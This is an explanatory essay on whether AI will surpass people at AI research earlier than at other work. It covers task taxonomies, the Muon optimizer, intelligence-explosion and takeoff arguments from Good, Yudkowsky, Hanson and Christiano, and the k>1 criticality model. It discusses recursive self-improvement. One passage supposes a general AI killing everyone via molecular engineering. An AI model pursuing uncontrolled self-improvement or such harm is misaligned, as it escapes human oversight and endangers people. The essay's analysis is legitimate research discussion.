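# Will AI be better at AI research than at other work? The case for expecting it and the case against

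## What would it mean for AI to be unusually good at AI research?

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the work of making AI systems better. It includes thinking up new training methods, writing code, running experiments, gathering data, evaluating the results and keeping large training jobs running. Until a few years ago people did nearly all of it, but AI systems now do a growing share. Researchers disagree about whether AI will become good at AI R&D earlier than at most other work, at about the same time, or later. The answer affects how fast AI might improve once it takes a large part in its own development.

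### The parts of AI research

Definitions of AI R&D differ on whether to include work on chips. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines AI R&D as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, including the design and manufacture of better chips when it serves that purpose. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) leaves out chip design and covers only the daily work of AI researchers and engineers. The narrower definition is better for comparing skills, because making chips is a separate trade.

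Most leading laboratories divide this work between two overlapping roles. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, look for bugs and build datasets. People have long expected AI to automate the two roles unevenly. Owen interviewed eight researchers and engineers in 2024, and all of them expected automation over the next five years to centre on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results.

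*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, published in June 2026 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, proposes a much finer breakdown, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a US database of about 1,000 occupations and their tasks, but its tasks are broader. Its nearest entry to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose first task is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an engineer does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies Epoch AI's scheme to the company's own use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run code over many steps). It gives the six categories as Decide (what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources), Design (research ideas and engineering specifications), Build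 (code and datasets), Run (training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users), Analyze (experiments, models and outside work) and Communicate (findings, feedback and decisions).

Each category splits further. Run, for instance, includes monitoring runs, operating the hardware and keeping the public service reliable. Monitoring runs includes tasks such as catching a problem during training. Epoch AI rates every task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request under supervision, and at 5, it works with little or no human involvement.

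The ratings are the authors' own judgements, which Epoch AI describes as quite subjective. The list is also based on how people work now. AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, and some tasks might become unnecessary. For example, a team of AI agents may not need a memo summarising the key takeaways. So the share of tasks at level 5 could stay well below 100% even after AI had taken over the substance of the work.

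### From an idea to a changed training run

One modest improvement, an optimizer named Muon, illustrates how these parts fit together. A language model learns by slightly adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, after each batch of text. The optimizer is the rule that turns the model's errors into adjustments. The usual choice had been AdamW, which calculates the adjustment for each weight separately. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) proposed handling whole blocks of weights at once.

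Most of a model's weights are in rectangular tables, or matrices. Muon takes the running average of recent adjustments to a matrix and orthogonalizes it, keeping the directions of the adjustment but evening out their strengths. (In symbols, if the averaged adjustment is M = UΣVᵀ, Muon uses approximately UVᵀ and drops the strengths, Σ.) This gives more influence to directions that would otherwise have had little effect on the model.

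The first tests of Muon were very small. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, Muon cut the record for training a model to 94% accuracy from 3.3 seconds to 2.6 on an A100 chip. It also improved the speed record for matching the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 1.35. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, Muon reached its target about 25% faster than AdamW, according to PyTorch, the project behind a widely used library for training neural networks. These tests did not show whether Muon would work on a model hundreds of times larger.

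Muon first needed two changes. The typical entry in an orthogonalized matrix with m rows and n columns has size 1/√max(m, n), so the steps shrink as the matrices grow, from about 0.03 when the longer side is 1,000 to 0.01 when it is 10,000. Researchers at Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, multiplied the update by √max(m, n) to cancel this effect, and then by a constant that brings the step size close to AdamW's. They also added weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. *MeqMuon* (2026), a later paper on the same family of methods, gives the constant as 0.2 for Moonshot's models Moonlight and Kimi K2 and 0.18 for DeepSeek-V4, a rival laboratory's model.

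Another fault of Muon was that attention logits, the scores that govern how strongly one word in a text draws on another, could keep growing. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on another large model, describes a fix its engineers took from Kimi K2's optimizer. Whenever a score passes a threshold after an update, the software scales down the weights that produce it. The engineers also had to rework how they split Muon's calculation across many chips and fit it into the chips' memory. By 2026 developers had used Muon to train GLM-5 as well, a model with 744 billion weights.

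Every category on Epoch AI's list played a part in this. People had to decide that optimizers were worth the time, design the method, which was the only mathematical step, write the code, pay for and monitor the runs, and notice the growing scores. Other laboratories then got the method because it was published. OpenAI describes a similar chain inside the company, and adds that a failure at any part of it can constrain the entire loop.

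AI systems can now carry out stretches of this work on their own. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had set a coding agent to improve the training of a small language model and left it running for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together, they sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. The experiment resembles the early work on Muon, when trials took seconds or minutes. People made the later repairs to Muon at a scale where a failed trial is expensive, and Karpathy's experiment has little bearing on whether an agent could have made them.

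### Self-improvement, takeoff and the crossing date

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, which then do that work better still. Some laboratories use the term only for the end point of this process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, applies it to a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says that no such system exists yet. In a looser sense, the term covers partial automation too, so an engineer who uses one model to write training code for the next is already taking part in a weak version of the process. Early theorists imagined something more self-contained, a "seed AI" that would understand and rewrite its own design.

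Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It can be fast or slow. Many writers call a very fast takeoff, in which AI's improvements to AI build on one another, an "intelligence explosion". Toner and colleagues quote the phrase from the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote it in 1964.

The crossing date of a kind of work is the date at which AI matches skilled humans at it. This date can move by decades depending on whether price counts. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. But they are cheap enough to compete with human workers for only 0.3% of job tasks, and if robot prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. A good deal of physical work has therefore crossed or come close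 if only ability counts, but almost none has if price counts too.

AI could match people at individual tasks and still be unable to run a field without them. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, judges when a whole sector has been automated by imagining that all the humans in it leave. AI reaches "adequacy" when the sector would still produce something without them. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI systems would do more damage than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise productivity. At parity, people would probably still be better at many subtasks, so the date when AI overtakes people at AI R&D as a whole should fall somewhere between parity and supremacy.

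### Lead, in step and lag

AI is unusually good at AI R&D if it compares better with skilled humans there than it does at other work. Because the comparison is with people, it doesn't depend on how hard the work is in itself. AI research may be very hard for people and machines alike, and AI could still match people there first. AI can also come out far ahead in a field simply because people are poor at it, as pocket calculators did at long division.

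AI R&D leads if its crossing date comes well before that of most other work, is in step if the dates are about the same, and lags if its date comes later. The dates in this table are invented and given in years from an arbitrary start.

| Kind of work | AI R&D leads | AI R&D is in step | AI R&D lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating contracts | Year 4 | Year 4 | Year 4 |
| Bookkeeping | Year 5 | Year 5 | Year 5 |
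| Writing business software | Year 6 | Year 6 | Year 6 |
| Legal research | Year 7 | Year 7 | Year 7 |
| Planning drug trials | Year 9 | Year 9 | Year 9 |
| **AI R&D** | **Year 2** | **Year 6** | **Year 12** |

Only the last row differs between the columns. If every date were ten years later, AI R&D would still lead in the left-hand column, so a lead implies nothing about how soon any of this happens. AI R&D can also be in step with other work without AI matching people at every kind of work at the same time. In the middle column, AI matches translators two years before it matches AI researchers, and planners of drug trials three years after. A lag was once close to the conventional forecast. In a 2024 review of surveys of AI researchers, Owen found wide disagreement about dates but more agreement that AI research would be among the harder occupations to automate fully.

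A single row for AI R&D also combines sixty-odd tasks that AI could take over at different times. Suppose AI matched people at building and running experiments in year 2, but at deciding which experiments were worth running only in year 12. AI R&D would lead other work if judged by the first date and lag if judged by the second. For this reason, the task list splits any task whose parts AI might plausibly take over at very different times. Actual use is uneven too. OpenAI found that its researchers' use of coding agents grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

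The comparison also depends on what "other work" includes. If it includes nursing and general repairs, which current robots can hardly do at all, AI R&D has an advantage that has nothing to do with research and that bookkeeping and legal research share. It is more informative to compare AI R&D with other work that a person can do at a computer.

In a 2022 exchange with Nate Soares, a fellow researcher on the risks of advanced AI, Paul Christiano asked why anyone should expect AI to be especially good at advancing AI, compared with human researchers and engineers. He argued that the default expectation is that AI will be about as good at AI research as at other work.

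### Three claims that can come apart

Three claims can each be true without the others, but people often conflate them: AI is good at AI R&D, AI is better at AI R&D than at other work, and AI's contribution speeds up progress in AI.

An AI system that designs and runs training experiments as well as a typical researcher at a leading laboratory would be good at AI R&D by any ordinary standard. But if AI had matched the typical accountant, translator and paralegal three years earlier, and had since far surpassed them, it would be worse at AI R&D, relative to people, than at most of its other work.

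AI is much further ahead in chess than in AI research. Cotra observes that computers on their own now win more chess games per dollar than teams of humans and computers. When Cotra wrote in April 2026, AI agents were clearly adding to productivity at AI companies, but Cotra guessed that if they had to do all the research alone, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. One board game can't show that AI R&D lags most other work, but it does show why an impressive result in AI research isn't, on its own, evidence that AI is better at AI research than at other work.

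AI could have a relative advantage in research and still be poor at it, if it were even worse at everything else.

AI could be very good at one part of AI research without speeding up the whole by as much. If a project takes ten weeks, four of them for coding, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes almost six and a half weeks. Anthropic's standard test, in which a model must make a small training program run faster, also covers only part of the work. In April 2026 the company's best model made the program run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speed-up. OpenAI also expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its counts of code and experiments, because researchers will have to put more of their effort into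 the tasks AI does worst, and computing power limits what they can try.

But AI can speed up research while it is still worse than people at research as a whole, and even if it is no better at research than at bookkeeping. Farm machinery can't farm alone, yet Cotra thinks yields would fall by well over 90% without it. Toner and colleagues describe a workshop participant from an AI company who had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have made unaided.

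## Why did early theorists expect AI to excel at improving itself?

### Good's argument

The oldest version of the argument is about intellectual work in general, not AI research in particular. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an intelligence explosion would then follow. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord spells out the repetition that Good left implicit, in which one system designs a second, the second designs a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work in general, including AI R&D.

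Good's argument treats AI R&D as only one of the many kinds of intellectual work people do. Suppose AI overtakes translators in year 4, AI researchers in year 6 and, last of all, planners of drug trials in year 9. Good's machine can't exist before year 9, because it must surpass people at all such work. The deduction would work just as well if AI overtook AI researchers in year 2 or year 9, so it is compatible with any order. But the picture behind it, in which one general ability rises and every skill rises with it, implies that AI would improve at AI R&D in step with other work.

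Good had also assumed much more than the conclusion needs. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that an AI could be very good at computer science, and so at building better AI, without being very good at charming and manipulating people. Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had been giving reasons to expect something like this since at least 2000.

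### The missing "codic cortex"

People have a visual cortex, a part of the brain that evolved for vision, but no comparable part for reading computer code. In the mailing-list message *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) imagined an AI that had one.

A human programmer checking a tic-tac-toe program reads it line by line, works out what each line should do, and builds an argument that the whole program plays the game. Unless the program is very small, the programmer soon loses track and falls back on a general idea of what the code is supposed to do. An AI with a codic cortex, a sensory system for code, would perceive all the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory. It would notice a missing safety check as directly as a person sees the edge of a knife. Yudkowsky suggested building this kind of perception by running each line on perhaps a hundred typical inputs and a thousand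 random ones to get a rough idea of what the line does. The codic cortex would only perceive code, so the rest of the AI's mind would have to write it.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) compares a human programmer to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex and must paint a picture one pixel at a time. He concludes that an AI with a sense for code, or "codic modality", "may not need to wait for human-equivalent general intelligence" before it could beat people at programming. The 2013 paper similarly suggests that an AI with roughly the general intelligence of *Homo erectus*, an extinct human ancestor, could be far better at programming than at anything else, just as chess programs are good only at chess.

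This argument supports the view that AI will be better at AI R&D than at other work, because it concerns how bad humans are at writing code. But it covers only code, and gives no reason to expect that AI would early on become good at choosing experiments or interpreting strange results.

A bigger problem with this argument is that people have no special brain area for bookkeeping or contract law either. In his 2000 message, Yudkowsky wrote that a spreadsheet is not a "budgetary cortex", but that an AI with a real one might be a fine and profitable thing to have. That AI would have the same kind of advantage over bookkeepers as a codic cortex would give it over programmers. He also noted that Garry Kasparov, then the world's best-known chess player, had no chess cortex and made do with a visual one. Computers beat Kasparov in 1997, more than twenty years before they could write much useful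 software, so we can't use people's lack of a suitable cortex to predict which of these skills AI will master first.

### Moravec's paradox

The codic cortex is a special case of a general idea about evolution. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers could play checkers like an adult but couldn't see or move like a one-year-old, a pattern now known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that animals have had about a billion years to evolve perception and movement, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People find reasoning hard because it evolved so recently, and machines have plenty of room to do it better.

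Erdil's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Epoch AI, 2024) gives a more careful version. The human brain has around 100 trillion connections, but the genome has only about 3 billion letters, far too few to specify each connection. So evolution must have shaped the brain's general layout and its method of learning, and each person learns the rest in a lifetime. Erdil estimates that leading AI systems already use at least as much computing power as a brain does, and far more data. Where people still do better, they must have better algorithms.

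Evolution would have had time to refine those algorithms only for skills that are very old and made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but research meets neither. As a rough test for such skills, Erdil suggests comparing the best people with the typical person after equal training. Where selection has been strong, people end up much alike. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another for genetic reasons.

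The list of early candidates for automation that comes out of this does include AI research:

| Earlier | Later |
|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research | Car repair |
| Software engineering | Plumbing |
| Novels, music and digital art | Surgery |
| Much of senior management that people can do remotely | |

The evolutionary argument gives reason to expect AI to excel at AI research before plumbing, but the same reasoning applies to mathematics, writing novels, management and almost any other desk job. If any desk job comes first, it is software engineering, because programmers have left far more public examples of their work than researchers have. Erdil calls the lack of abundant, high-quality data the one roadblock to automating research. The evolutionary argument favors mathematics, where AI has since advanced very quickly, as much as it favors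 programming.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the general pattern and that it depends on which tasks people choose to discuss. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as picking hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. AI researchers mostly ignore these two groups, which leaves the tasks where people and machines differ. The essay also doubts that a machine could acquire reasoning separately from the older abilities that underlie it. Computer vision, it adds, was once a standard example of a task hard for machines, but improved dramatically in 2012 and 2013, when researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips. The objection about task selection applies less to Erdil's version, because it compares jobs that people do for a living, but Erdil also calls it speculative and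 treats it as one signal among many.

### How AI actually learned to program

The language models behind today's coding systems learned to program much as they learned to write English, by predicting text that people had written, and were not given a special sense for code. In the 2022 exchange with Soares, Christiano used this as an argument against the codic cortex. He said the systems on course to speed up research were picking up human styles and tools, without any new form of perception.

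That is strong evidence against the codic cortex as a forecast of how AI would come to program. It is weaker evidence against the expectation that AI would overtake programmers early, because AI might do so in some other way. Language models do have something a little like the ability Yudkowsky described. Erdil notes that many of them can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about the text fairly accurately, which no person can do. A model can read much of a program in the same way, but it can also read a contract or a medical history like that, so this advantage applies to legal research as much as to AI research. If AI is further ahead at programming than at other desk work, the reason is probably how it learns to program rather than what human brains lack.

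### An AI that rewrites itself

The other early reason does apply to AI R&D in particular, because an AI could work on its own design, as Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI to do. People can't observe their individual neurons or change how their brains form memories, but a seed AI could inspect and rewrite the corresponding processes in itself. It would also never get bored, and could carry out long chains of simple steps far faster than a person.

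Yudkowsky contrasted this with every earlier kind of progress. Human knowledge has grown faster and faster because each discovery makes others easier, but human brains have hardly changed. He called this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, the gains improve the intelligence that produced them, so the next round starts with both a better researcher and more knowledge.

The 2002 chapter is cautious about the early stages of self-improvement. A young seed AI would understand only small pieces of itself, and programmers would need to give it a simple, clear measure of success for each piece. At first it would contribute very little compared with the programmers. Later it might do a significant part of the work, but overall progress would still depend on their creativity. After that, it would start making the same kinds of improvements as the programmers, though they would still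 be better at it. The chapter warns that nobody can rely on self-improvement to turn an unintelligent program into an intelligent one.

Some of this has held up well. Karpathy's coding agent, for example, worked on a narrow problem with a clear score, as Yudkowsky expected of an early system.

The argument from self-inspection has held up less well. A seed AI could read its own design because people would have written it. A language model's abilities lie in billions of weights that no one chose individually, and the model has no built-in understanding of what they do. When it helps make a successor, it mostly works with training code, data and experimental results, which human researchers can read too. Self-inspection, the one advantage that wouldn't also apply to bookkeeping or law, has so far helped little.

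### What k > 1 means

Whether an AI's improvements to itself lead to more depends on how many further improvements each one lets the system find, on average. Yudkowsky borrowed the symbol k for this number from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor gives rise to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. For AI, k > 1 is the criticality threshold.

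Small differences around 1 matter a great deal. Here is what happens to a first batch of 100 improvements at two values of k.

| Round | New improvements, k = 0.9 | New improvements, k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 110 |
| 2 | 81 | 121 |
| 10 | 35 | 259 |
| 25 | 7 | 1,083 |
| 50 | Fewer than 1 | 11,739 |

At k = 0.9, the first hundred improvements eventually lead to nine hundred more, as the total approaches 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000. The process then stops, and people have to restart it. At k = 1.1, the total has no limit as long as k stays at that value.

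The table doesn't specify how long a round takes. At k = 1.1, the number of new improvements doubles about every seven rounds, which is a week if a round takes a day, or seven years if it takes a year because each round needs a new model and new chips. Christiano objects to the threshold along these lines. He expects k to pass 1 well before takeoff, without any sudden change, while AI improves slowly but at an increasing rate. On that view, forecasting takeoff means measuring how fast AI is improving now and extrapolating.

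Yudkowsky's own example from physics supports the point. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because the reaction depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that come out late, when atoms produced by fission break down. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

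For this reason, Yudkowsky's explosive scenario requires a k well above 1 from improvements that the AI can use quickly, for example by rewriting its software or getting more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky also described two other scenarios. In a "fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more work and the process soon stalls. In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it arguably is for the world economy, and AI speeds up growth gradually. Christiano's objection is stronger against treating k = 1 as a decisive threshold than against the explosive scenario, where the disagreement is about how long a round takes and how large k is.

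We also can't infer from k how good AI is at AI R&D compared with other work. AI could overtake bookkeepers and AI researchers in the same month and still have a k of 1.1. It could also overtake researchers years before bookkeepers but have a k of 0.9 because the remaining improvements were very hard.

Yudkowsky had a separate reason to think that self-improvement could take off before AI matched human computer scientists. Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything, by trying an enormous number of variations. An AI with less insight than a good computer scientist might make up for it by trying many more changes, and unlike natural selection, it could use each gain in its next search. Yudkowsky was unsure how far this would go. The same paper allows for the possibility that AI can't build better AI than people do until it can really do computer science, in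 which case people would have to do the work until then.

### Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky's best-known opponent was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The two argued on a blog in late 2008, and Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the posts. ("Foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff.)

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in private until it can take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. But it lost most of its funding in the early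 1970s and broke up, and its tools don't seem to have made it radically productive even at improving its tools. Hanson thought this was because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because better software helped the team a little but didn't change the brains doing the designing. He argued that an AI's work could directly improve the AI itself. Hanson didn't see why AI systems should gain more from their past successes than teams of people with good tools do.

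Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how easily AI projects could copy each other's improvements. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky observed that early humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees couldn't copy human genes, while poor countries can catch up with rich ones because they can copy technology. A single AI project would pull ahead only if others couldn't copy its improvements. Yudkowsky thought they probably couldn't, but he took the rapid progress of open-source chess programs, which shared their methods, as evidence for Hanson's view. The spread of Muon among competing laboratories also supports Hanson.

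Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. In *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks how one small project could come to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, when everyone else is already trying as hard as they can. Hanson compares the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that something called industry is coming and involves iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square, but industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

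Most of this concerns one project's lead over other projects, not AI's lead at AI research over its other skills. Every laboratory in the world could have AI that was unusually good at AI research without any of them pulling ahead. But Hanson's view of intelligence is relevant to how AI's skills compare. In the 2014 post, he treats "intelligence" as just a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which draws on many separate modules. On this view, a system that was much better at innovation in general would need better versions of thousands of modules, so it would already be better at most other things, and its skill at AI R&D couldn't be far ahead of its other skills.

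Hanson's view looks weaker now than it did in 2014. He expected software to need centuries to rival human abilities, and in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen the choice of overall architecture make a huge difference. Since then, a few general training methods have produced systems that can translate, write code and answer legal questions without a separately built module for each. That makes a sudden, broad advance easier to imagine, but it gives no reason to expect AI to improve more at AI research than at other work, since a general method improves other skills too.

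### What the argument was for

By 2022 several researchers were asking why MIRI had spent so long on recursive self-improvement, when AI was advancing quickly without much of it. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger replied that the critics had forgotten the argument's original audience. Around 2008, most people who discussed the subject thought that human-level AI was impossible, that it could never become far more capable than people, or that it would have little effect on economic growth. Recursive self-improvement was a simple way to show them that AI could far surpass people, and it didn't have to be a forecast of how the first such AI would come about.

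A commenter on the post called this history misleading, because the Singularity Institute had actually intended to build a seed AI. The commenter cited the institute's website from about 2006 and a 2011 debate in which Yudkowsky jokingly called the institute the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". Yudkowsky's 2002 chapter supports the commenter. In it, he describes seed AI as his own route to AI beyond the human level and says he will try to build a mind as soon as the institute finds the money. The two accounts are closer than they seem, since Soares and Bensinger agree that seed AI was one of Yudkowsky's top guesses before deep learning (the training of large neural networks) began to work. They say it seemed at the time that progress would require a real understanding of intelligence, and that anyone who had that understanding could build a small, clean system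 and let it take over improving itself.

Soares and Bensinger still argue that AI will go far beyond people, but their claim doesn't require AI to become good at AI research early. They describe how a first general AI with a complicated, messy design might master molecular engineering well enough to kill everyone before it works out how to improve itself. They still see a decent chance that self-improvement will matter early on. In the exchange with Christiano, however, Soares added that self-improvement is easier to start in a clean design than in a huge, opaque model, which is what AI developers have ended up building.

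## Why might a sceptic expect AI research to keep step with other work?

### Christiano's argument

Christiano was answering a remark by Soares and Bensinger that people "might be able to fumble their way" to a powerful AI that had done little to improve itself. He replied that this required no fumbling, because it was what anyone should expect without a special reason to think otherwise. His argument comes down to four premises:

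1. Improving AI is one of many activities that people carry out.
2. AI is better at some activities than at others, so it will overtake people at different activities at different times.
3. Without special information about AI R&D, nobody has grounds for placing it near the front or the back of that order.
4. Within AI R&D, AI will take over some parts while people still add something in others, so the pace of progress will rise gradually.

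If premises 1 to 3 are right, AI will probably overtake people at many other activities before it overtakes them at AI R&D. Premise 4 is about speed. Christiano expected AI to accelerate its own development over years rather than all at once, though he still considered that fairly rapid.

He also observed that in 2022, AI for software engineering was behaving much like AI for other kinds of work and looked likely to reach the human level at broadly the same time. But the premises of his argument don't depend on that observation. Premise 3 applies an old rule of thumb in probability, which is to treat possibilities as equally likely when you know nothing that distinguishes them.

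### The 15–60% estimate

Christiano guessed that AI would surpass people at somewhere between 15% and 60% of tasks before it surpassed them at AI R&D. He gave this range a 50% chance of containing the true share, and said he had made the numbers up.

He didn't say how to divide the other half of the probability. If we split it evenly, there is a 25% chance that AI R&D comes before the range, among the first 15% of tasks. The table compares this reading of his estimate with a purely random order.

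| Share of tasks at which AI surpasses people before AI R&D | Christiano's range, with the other half split evenly | Purely random order |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 25% | 15% |
| 15% to 60% | 50% | 45% |
| Over 60% | 25% | 40% |

On this reading, Christiano expected AI R&D to come somewhat earlier than it would by chance. The even split is only an assumption, but the midpoint of the range, 37.5%, also falls before the halfway point. His numbers are therefore compatible with taking a lead quite seriously, since a one-in-four chance is not small.

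The estimate also depends on which tasks count. Suppose that a third of all tasks are physical, and that AI surpasses people at AI R&D before it surpasses them at any physical task. Then 15–60% of all tasks would be 22.5–90% of the tasks a person can do at a computer, and AI R&D might come close to last among desk work. Christiano didn't specify which tasks he meant, so we can't learn much from his range about how AI R&D compares with other desk work.

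### One hundred kinds of work in random order

Suppose AI overtakes people at 100 kinds of work, including AI R&D, one at a time and in an order nobody can predict. AI R&D is then equally likely to come at any point in that order, so the chance that it is among the first five is 5%.

How large a lead an early place gives AI R&D depends on how long the whole sequence takes. The next table shows how far AI R&D would be ahead of the midpoint of the sequence if the crossing dates were evenly spaced.

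| Place of AI R&D in the order | Chance of this place or an earlier one | Lead if all the crossings take ten years | Lead if they take two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1% | 5 years | 1 year |
| 5th | 5% | 4.6 years | 11 months |
| 15th | 15% | 3.6 years | 9 months |
| 25th | 25% | 2.6 years | 6 months |
| 50th | 50% | Under a month | Under a week |
| 75th | 75% | 2.5 years behind | 6 months behind |

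If the crossings are spread over ten years, there is a 30% chance that AI R&D is at least two years ahead of the midpoint. If they are spread over two years, a two-year lead is impossible, because even the first to cross is only one year ahead of the midpoint. So two people could agree about the order and still disagree about whether AI R&D leads by enough to matter.

*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates about a 15% chance that AI will go from being able to do 20% of economic tasks to being able to do all of them in less than a year, and about a 60% chance that this will take less than five years. These estimates are about what AI could readily do, so slow adoption by businesses wouldn't affect them. One reason the paper gives for a fast transition is that an AI able to do all the tasks might not be much harder to build than one able to do a fifth of them.

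The estimate starts at 20% of tasks, so it doesn't cover the early period when a large lead would begin. AI may take much longer to get through the first fifth of tasks than any later fifth. In that case, if AI research fell within the first fifth, its lead would be longer than the table shows. But an AI that overtook AI researchers early might bring forward all the later dates, which would shorten the lead.

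If AI R&D consisted of sixty tasks, roughly the number on Epoch AI's list, scattered at random through the order in which AI becomes able to do the economy's tasks, the chance that at least one was in the first 5% would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The chance that at least one was in the last 5% would be the same. AI would therefore almost certainly start helping with AI research early, and some part of the research would almost certainly need people until late. This fits premise 4, although tasks in the same job resemble one another and would really be less scattered. Any other job with sixty tasks would have the same odds, so this doesn't make AI R&D special.

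### How fast would AI take over from people?

Christiano defended gradual change at more length in 2021, in written discussions with Yudkowsky and Cotra. He claimed that when AI takes over from people as the main source of AI progress, it will at first improve itself at roughly the same pace as people had been improving it. If AI were by then improving itself much faster than people could, he argued, it would have taken over sooner, when it was only slightly faster.

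A commenter on the discussion proposed a simple equation for this:

da/dt = h + ra

Here a is the quality of AI, h is the speed at which people improve it, and ra is AI's own contribution, which grows as AI gets better. Suppose people add 10 units of quality a year. When AI adds 1 unit, total progress is 11 units a year, and when AI adds 5, it is 15. When AI contributes as much as people do, the total is 20, twice the old speed. Unless AI's quality or r jumps, progress has to pass through every speed between 10 and 20 units a year.

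Christiano called this the right kind of model, though he preferred more complicated ones. He expected AI's efficiency to double about once a year while people did the research, and about every six months once AI did most of it. In his most extreme plausible case, the next doubling would take three months. If the time kept halving, the six-month doubling and all those after it would fit into a single year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months), so a gradual start wouldn't guarantee that progress stayed slow.

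In practice, the halving would run into delays. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, although developers can refine an existing model much faster. According to Ord's mathematical analysis for Forethought in August 2026, growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time for each trip round the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. That time couldn't shrink to zero if each trip included a three-month training run.

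Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought that an AI needing two years to improve itself explosively would come before one needing two hours. Christiano expected a gap of years between them, because he thought the time required would fall along a smooth curve, perhaps halving each year. Yudkowsky doubted that the curve would be smooth. He thought AI might be like early humans, whose abilities took off only above a certain level, and that an AI below that level might get nowhere alone, however long it had. Another commenter compared this to a locomotive without pistons, which moves only as fast as people can push it until the pistons are added, and then accelerates to full speed. Someone pointed out in reply that real steam engines had no such moment, since the first ones were inefficient pumps, too weak to move their own weight.

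AI research is more like the steam engine than the incomplete locomotive, because AI systems that couldn't run a laboratory alone are already useful inside one. But Christiano's claim about timescales doesn't determine which kind of work AI will match people at first. AI could take over AI research quite gradually and still finish five years before it matched accountants. The claim counts against only one way for AI research to get ahead, in which AI goes from useless at it to far better than people within weeks, while the rest of the economy stays as it was.

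### How often does technology jump?

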